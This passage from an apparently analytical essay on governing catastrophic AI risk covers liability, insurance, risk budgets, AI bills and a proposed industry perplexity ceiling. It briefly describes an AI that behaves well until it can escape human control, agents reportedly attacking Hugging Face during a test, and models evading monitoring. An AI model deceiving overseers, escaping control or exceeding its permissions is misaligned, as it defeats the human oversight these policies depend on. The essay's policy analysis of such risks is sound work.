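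A shared catastrophe doesn't average out like this. If a single event decided all 10,000 cases, the gamble would carry a 10% chance of losing 180,000 years. So a developer whose decision affects everyone at once has no more reason to be bold than a single patient does.

### The risks of being careful

Principals who stop a gamble also impose losses on people who haven't agreed to them. About 60 million people die every year. If the tenth principal's AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year leads to six million more deaths. If the delay removes a 0.1% risk of extinction, it prevents eight million deaths on average, counting only people alive now. Modest changes to either assumption would make the delay cause more deaths than it prevents.

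Defenders of caution may reply that the gambler risks killing people, while those who delay only fail to save them. This distinction is less convincing when those who delay also stop somebody else from helping, since a person who blocks an ambulance does more than fail to rescue the patient. But few people would let the ambulance through if it had a real chance of killing everyone in town.

The argument from shares can also count against caution. Suppose wars and pandemics create a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and a new AI would permanently halve that risk but has a one-off 1% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The chance of surviving ten years is about 98% with or without the AI. Over fifty years it is 94% with the AI and 90% without. By the same arithmetic as before, blocking the AI reduces the value of everyone's share.

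Whether imposing a risk takes something from people who are never harmed depends on the baseline. In the argument from shares, a loss is any drop below what a share would have been worth if the gambler had done nothing. A supporter of the AI could instead measure losses against the world in which the AI goes ahead. The first baseline fits share preservation, which aims to leave people roughly where they were. People who have very little, or who are about to die, have the least reason to accept that baseline.

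Requiring everyone's consent would give the most cautious person the power the free driver had. Among the five voters, the risk would be 0.1%, and a sixth voter who accepted no risk would reduce it to zero. In that example, a complete ban did far less damage than letting the boldest voter decide, but the example assumed that too much risk was three times as bad as too little. Someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure could reasonably reject that assumption. People can also end a delay if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas extinction is permanent, although the deaths of people who die waiting are permanent too.

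Nozick thought that people who restrict others to protect themselves sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. If society forbids an epileptic to drive, the people made safer should help pay for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a factory they stop from using an unusually dangerous process. Nozick's rule covers important activities that almost everyone takes part in, and he admitted that whether an activity qualifies depends much on how one describes it. The tenth principal resembles the epileptic if we describe it as developing AI, as the others are, but it resembles the roulette player if we describe it as running a 5% risk of killing everyone.

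Patients who have to wait longer for a cure have a stronger claim, because they weren't endangering anyone. The principals made safer by the delay could pay for additional ordinary medical research in the meantime.

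## Limits on harm compared with limits on risk

Even if a gamble wrongs people who escape harm, the law could wait to step in until somebody gets hurt, as it often does. A restaurant needs no permission to try a new recipe, but customers can sue if the food poisons them. Airlines and nuclear power stations, by contrast, have to show they are safe before they operate.

### When penalties after harm are enough

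In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared liability, which makes people pay for damage they cause, with regulation, which tells them beforehand what precautions to take. The choice depends on whether the people creating a risk understand it better than the authorities do, whether they could pay for the damage, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

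Liability works well when companies know their own risks and can pay. Suppose one of ten chemical companies has a 1% chance of a leak that would do $10 billion of damage, and a $20 million filter would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million. If that company knows it is the dangerous one and would have to pay for the damage, it buys the filter. A regulator who can't tell the companies apart has to order ten filters for $200 million, twice the expected harm. Liability also costs little to administer, because courts get involved only after a leak.

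If the damage and the cost of the precaution are both a thousand times larger, an AI company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, so a $20 billion precaution that removes the risk would leave the world $80 billion better off. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has. It expects to pay only $10 billion, so it declines the precaution.

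In general, a company worth W that has a probability p of causing damage D, and a probability s of having to pay for it, will spend up to

p × s × min(W, D)

on removing the risk. The table applies this to a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, where any precaution costing less than $100 billion would be worthwhile for society.

| Company's worth | Chance that it has to pay | Most it would spend on removing the risk |
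|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 100% | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $10 billion |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | 100% | $0.1 billion |

Liability is therefore weakest against small companies, which is a problem if a principal with a small share can endanger everyone. It also gives a company no reason to make a disaster smaller unless the damage falls below what the company is worth. A measure that cut the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $80 billion to the world but nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way.

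The chance of a successful lawsuit may also be low. If criminals use a model that anyone can download, the victims may never learn which model it was, and its developer may be in another country.

AI companies know more about their systems than any government does, which favours liability. But their advantage is smaller than the chemical company's, because outside reviewers have doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk it poses. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. It is therefore generally best to use both.

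### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in cases where an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more.

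In the example, suppose the company's carelessness also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million in damage. Ordinary compensation for that accident adds only $20 million to what the company expects to pay. The expected harm still exceeds the company's expected bill by about $90 billion, so a court could close the gap by adding $450 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, though an award of about $50 billion would be enough to make the company buy this precaution.

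A company worth $1 trillion could pay either sum, but if the smaller accident had less than a 9% chance of happening, the award needed to close the gap would exceed the company's value. American courts might also refuse to award $50 billion in punitive damages on top of $100 million in compensation, a ratio of 500 to 1. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

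Another difficulty is that the company might spend $1 billion on preventing the smaller accidents and leave the catastrophic risk alone. That would save it $90 billion in expected damages, but the catastrophic risk would be just as high and there would be no smaller accidents to warn people of it. Weil responds to this objection in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, arguing that damages should depend heavily on how far precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger one. That is sensible, but a court would have to work out how the two risks are connected when the catastrophe has never happened.

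Some dangers may give no warning. In Noema, Weil describes an AI that reveals, without causing a catastrophe, that it is not serving its users. Its owners then shut it down or reprogram it. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. A post for the Institute for Law & AI concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks when warnings are unlikely. It also notes that courts could not sensibly hold a company responsible for the risks its rivals take when it makes them hurry.

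Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that AI developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. His argument is strong for accidents that somebody survives and can trace, but for a shared catastrophe it depends on near misses being common and on courts interpreting them correctly.

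### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). If the company in the example had to insure the first $2 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $20 billion. It would still expect to lose $10 billion of its own money. Removing the risk would save the company both amounts, a total of $30 billion, which is more than the $20 billion price of the precaution.

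Compulsory insurance also gives insurers a reason to assess the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for poor safeguards or refuse to cover it, and a company without cover would have to stop. The insurance requirement therefore works partly as a risk limit that private firms enforce.

No insurer could pay out $2 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion in capital in 2024, and a catastrophe large enough to use all of it would probably also destroy much of what they had invested in. Insurers also wouldn't charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

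Nuclear power shows how governments handle a risk that private insurers won't fully cover. Since 1957 the United States has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and they must now also contribute to a shared pool if there is a serious accident. The insurance and the pool together would provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. The government also licenses and inspects reactors rather than relying on the insurance to keep them safe.

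### Choosing and dividing a risk budget

A risk budget starts with a limit on total risk. Suppose the ten principals agree that together they may create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The world would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years and about a 90% chance of avoiding it for a hundred. Scientific evidence can't settle whether that is acceptable, so people have to decide, perhaps by a supermajority vote of the kind Weitzman proposed.

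Equal division allows each principal a 0.01% risk. The nine careful ones, who each created a 0.1% risk before, would have to become ten times safer, and the tenth would have to become 500 times safer. This method is easy to understand, but it rewards a company for splitting in two to claim two allowances.

Dividing the allowance by share removes that incentive, because two halves of a company together get the same allowance as the whole. Each of the nine would get 0.011% and the tenth 0.001%. This fits share preservation well, although it lets rich principals create more danger than poor ones.

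An auction would let principals decide for themselves how much an allowance is worth. Suppose the budget is a hundred permits, each allowing a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The nine principals would each pay up to $1 billion per permit for ten permits, and the tenth would pay up to $3 billion per permit for fifty. The tenth gets fifty permits, and the nine divide the other fifty. If every winner pays the lowest winning bid, the price is $1 billion per permit.

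| Method | Each of the nine | The tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| By share | 0.011% | 0.001% |
| Auction | About 0.0056% | 0.05% |

The tenth now creates half of all the risk, but the total is still 0.1%, and the auction has raised $100 billion that the organisers could share among the people exposed. Each permit allows a one-in-100,000 chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so at $1 billion a permit the principals are paying $12,500 per expected death. That is far below the usual valuation of $10 million per life, which suggests that the risk budget is much too large, or at least that the principals gain very little from the last part of it.

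Newcomers are a problem for every method. If an eleventh principal gets an equal allowance, everyone else's falls to about 0.009%. If it has to buy one from the others, they can charge a high price or refuse to sell. The organisers could hold back a fifth of the budget, which would leave the original ten with 0.008% each and enough to give two newcomers the same allowance. After that, existing members would have to give up part of their allowances, or the total risk would have to rise.

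### Measuring a risk nobody has seen

Enforcing an allowance of 0.01% requires estimating risks that small, which testing alone can't do. Showing with 95% confidence that an activity causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 independent attempts without a disaster, and nobody can run tests whose failure would end the world. Engineers calculate such small risks for reactors by estimating how often each pump or valve fails and combining the results, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI system might go wrong.

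Experts would therefore disagree, and the rule for settling their disagreements would matter as much as the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01% a year, and three assessors put a project's yearly risk at 0.001%, 0.01% and 1%. The median estimate just meets the limit, but the average is about 0.34%, or 34 times the limit.

If the three are equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure to use, because as far as anyone can tell the project has a 0.34% chance of causing a catastrophe. But under a rule based on the average, one alarmed assessor could block almost any project, while a rule based on the middle estimate would ignore a third of the experts, however worried they were. One compromise is to use the average but count extreme figures only after the assessors who gave them have defended them to the others.

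In practice a regulator would probably set rules for things it can observe, such as a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it or the safeguards around it. These are only indirect measures of risk, and a company can follow the rules without being safe.

### Catching those who exceed their allowance

A risk limit is easier to enforce than a harm limit because inspectors can find a missing precaution much more often than the missing precaution causes a catastrophe. The trillion-dollar company saves $20 billion by leaving out the precaution. If inspectors have a 25% chance of noticing, a fine of more than $80 billion removes the temptation, and the company could pay it. If regulators can fine the company only after a catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of happening, the fine would have to be more than $2 trillion. The deposit that Tan suggested for the leader of a race works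 on the same principle.

A $10 billion company couldn't pay an $80 billion fine, so for small companies the regulator would need the power to stop the work.

Inspectors also need access, which companies have reasons to resist. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. A government inspector could read such material without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

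In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by bringing in evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic also proposes to track how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its agents and how it uses its computing power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

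Some principals may refuse to take part. Suppose one of the ten stays outside and creates a 0.06% risk. If the other nine keep their allowances of 0.01%, the total is 0.15%, which is 50% over the budget. If they insist on a total of 0.1%, they have only 0.04% left to divide, because the outsider has taken six times the allowance it would have had as a member. If the outsider creates a 5% risk, the nine can barely reduce the total by limiting their own risks. The members would have to penalize staying outside, for instance by refusing to sell the outsider advanced chips or let it into their markets. This could be enough to bring in a company that needs foreign suppliers, but the members would have to persuade a large country that makes its own chips.

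### What existing laws and bills limit

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025, is the closest existing measure to a limit on risk. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it must define in advance which risks they would accept, leave a margin for error and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. A developer can breach these commitments even if no one is harmed. But signing is voluntary, and each company sets its own acceptable level of risk, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. The underlying AI Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

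California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company that saved $20 billion by ignoring its plan would have to commit at least 20,000 violations before the fines matched the saving, so the law relies mostly on publicity. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

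Other American states have taken much the same approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus around published safety plans. A published plan can show that one company is taking more risk than the rest, but it doesn't oblige that company to take less.

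Three bills before Congress would do more. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but the bills differ in what a developer must do first.

| Measure | What it limits | Who chooses the level |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Going ahead when risk is unacceptable | The company, with official scrutiny |
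| SB 53 (California) | Departing from a published safety plan | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models the regulator finds dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | The regulator, case by case |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Releasing an advanced model without approval | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unsafe models, and the speed at which capabilities grow | The government |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, so it limits risk before any harm happens. But a licence for release would come too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had asked to release anything.

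The draft SAFE AI Act covers internal use too. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before the companies used or released them. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so it combines liability with prior limits, an approach that Shavell's model supports.

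Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months. Staff may be another constraint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan for pre-release checks, points out that such checks bind only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to carry them out. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than private firms could.

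Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill of its own, which Politico obtained in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A shared catastrophe would far exceed that threshold, so the bill's effect as a limit on risk depends on how probable the damage must be and who has to prove it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

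None of these measures includes a risk budget. Each applies to companies or models separately, so the total risk could rise as more developers pass the same test. The SAFE draft could limit how fast each company advances, but ten companies advancing at the permitted speed would still be more dangerous than two.

### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits among themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common ceiling based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

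Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that has N pieces, its loss is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N,

and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that predicts better has a lower score on both. On the logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him.

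Davidmanheim points out that the same limit would affect companies differently, because Anthropic's models cut each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 125 pieces and the other into 160, their losses per piece are 0.8 and 0.625, and a minimum of 0.68 would stop only the second. Measuring the loss per letter would largely solve this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test for all the companies.

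The measure also leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because loss doesn't record the reinforcement learning that companies use to improve a model after training it to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed the more capable o3.

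Kaplan's other objections are that a company could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

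Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that games the limit by never writing the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it much harder to judge whether an unusual training method was a trick or an honest choice. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would stockpile better algorithms and make a sudden advance once the limit was lifted. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and establish a standard that people could improve.

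A capability limit restrains companies before anyone gets hurt, but capability is only one part of risk. Two companies with equally capable models would face the same limit even if one guarded its model much better than the other. Kaplan's suggestion to measure evasion of monitoring is closer to what a risk limit requires.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the general idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal is, for now, an offer to negotiate. But OpenAI has already given something up by publishing its scores, which gave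 competitors a clearer picture of its progress, as Pachocki acknowledges in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down may break the law. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who overpay as a result can claim three times their losses. To customers, a joint promise to hold back better models could look like a cartel's promise to hold back oil. Dividing a risk budget among the companies would look even more like a cartel, because cartels also give their members quotas.

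On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

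The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself to prove one, and several people may favour a slowdown simply because they are all worried. An explicit treaty between companies would be much easier to attack, and good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, reasoning that it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was dangerous.

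That ruling still leaves companies free to ask jointly for a law and to obey one. If a regulator set the limit and divided the budget, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. A company can also adopt a limit by itself, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could use individually. But a company acting alone has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, which a common limit was meant to provide. A formal exemption may be hard to get. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

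Harm limits avoid this difficulty altogether, because each company can respond to the threat of lawsuits without talking to anyone.

### What common limits would cost

A limit delays good uses of AI along with bad ones. Suppose a rule delays benefits by a year, and the world loses $1 trillion as a result. If the disaster it guards against would do $10 trillion of damage, the rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability by at least ten percentage points. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, and a reduction in probability of about one in 80,000 would be enough. Whether a rule is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the size of the disaster, which is a reason to apply risk limits narrowly and leave recoverable damage to the courts.

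Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. A $1 billion safety assessment would cost a trillion-dollar company 0.1% of its value, but a $10 billion rival 10%. Free allowances for existing principals would have a similar effect. A ceiling on capability is fairer to newcomers because it stops the leaders from advancing while others catch up, but the total risk rises as more companies reach the most dangerous level permitted.

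The most serious drawback may be the power the limit gives to whoever enforces it. A government that can stop any AI project can favour its friends, punish its critics and exempt its own army. It would then gain influence while everyone else lost it, and share preservation would fail even without a catastrophe. An international body strong enough to restrain governments might be even more dangerous.

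This danger belongs in the same calculation as the others. Suppose an enforcement body has a 0.5% yearly chance of turning into a permanent tyranny, and people consider that as bad as a shared catastrophe. If the body cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 5.9% to 0.1%, the total risk falls to about 0.6%, and the body is well worth having. If the risk would have been only 0.6% without it, the body leaves the total risk about the same.

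The designers of a regulator could make it less dangerous by giving it less to decide. An inspector who can refuse a permit only for exceeding a published limit, and has to defend the refusal in court, has less power than one who can refuse for any reason. Several independent assessors would also be harder to corrupt than one. But each safeguard slows enforcement, and a company willing to take the risk could use the extra time to finish its project.
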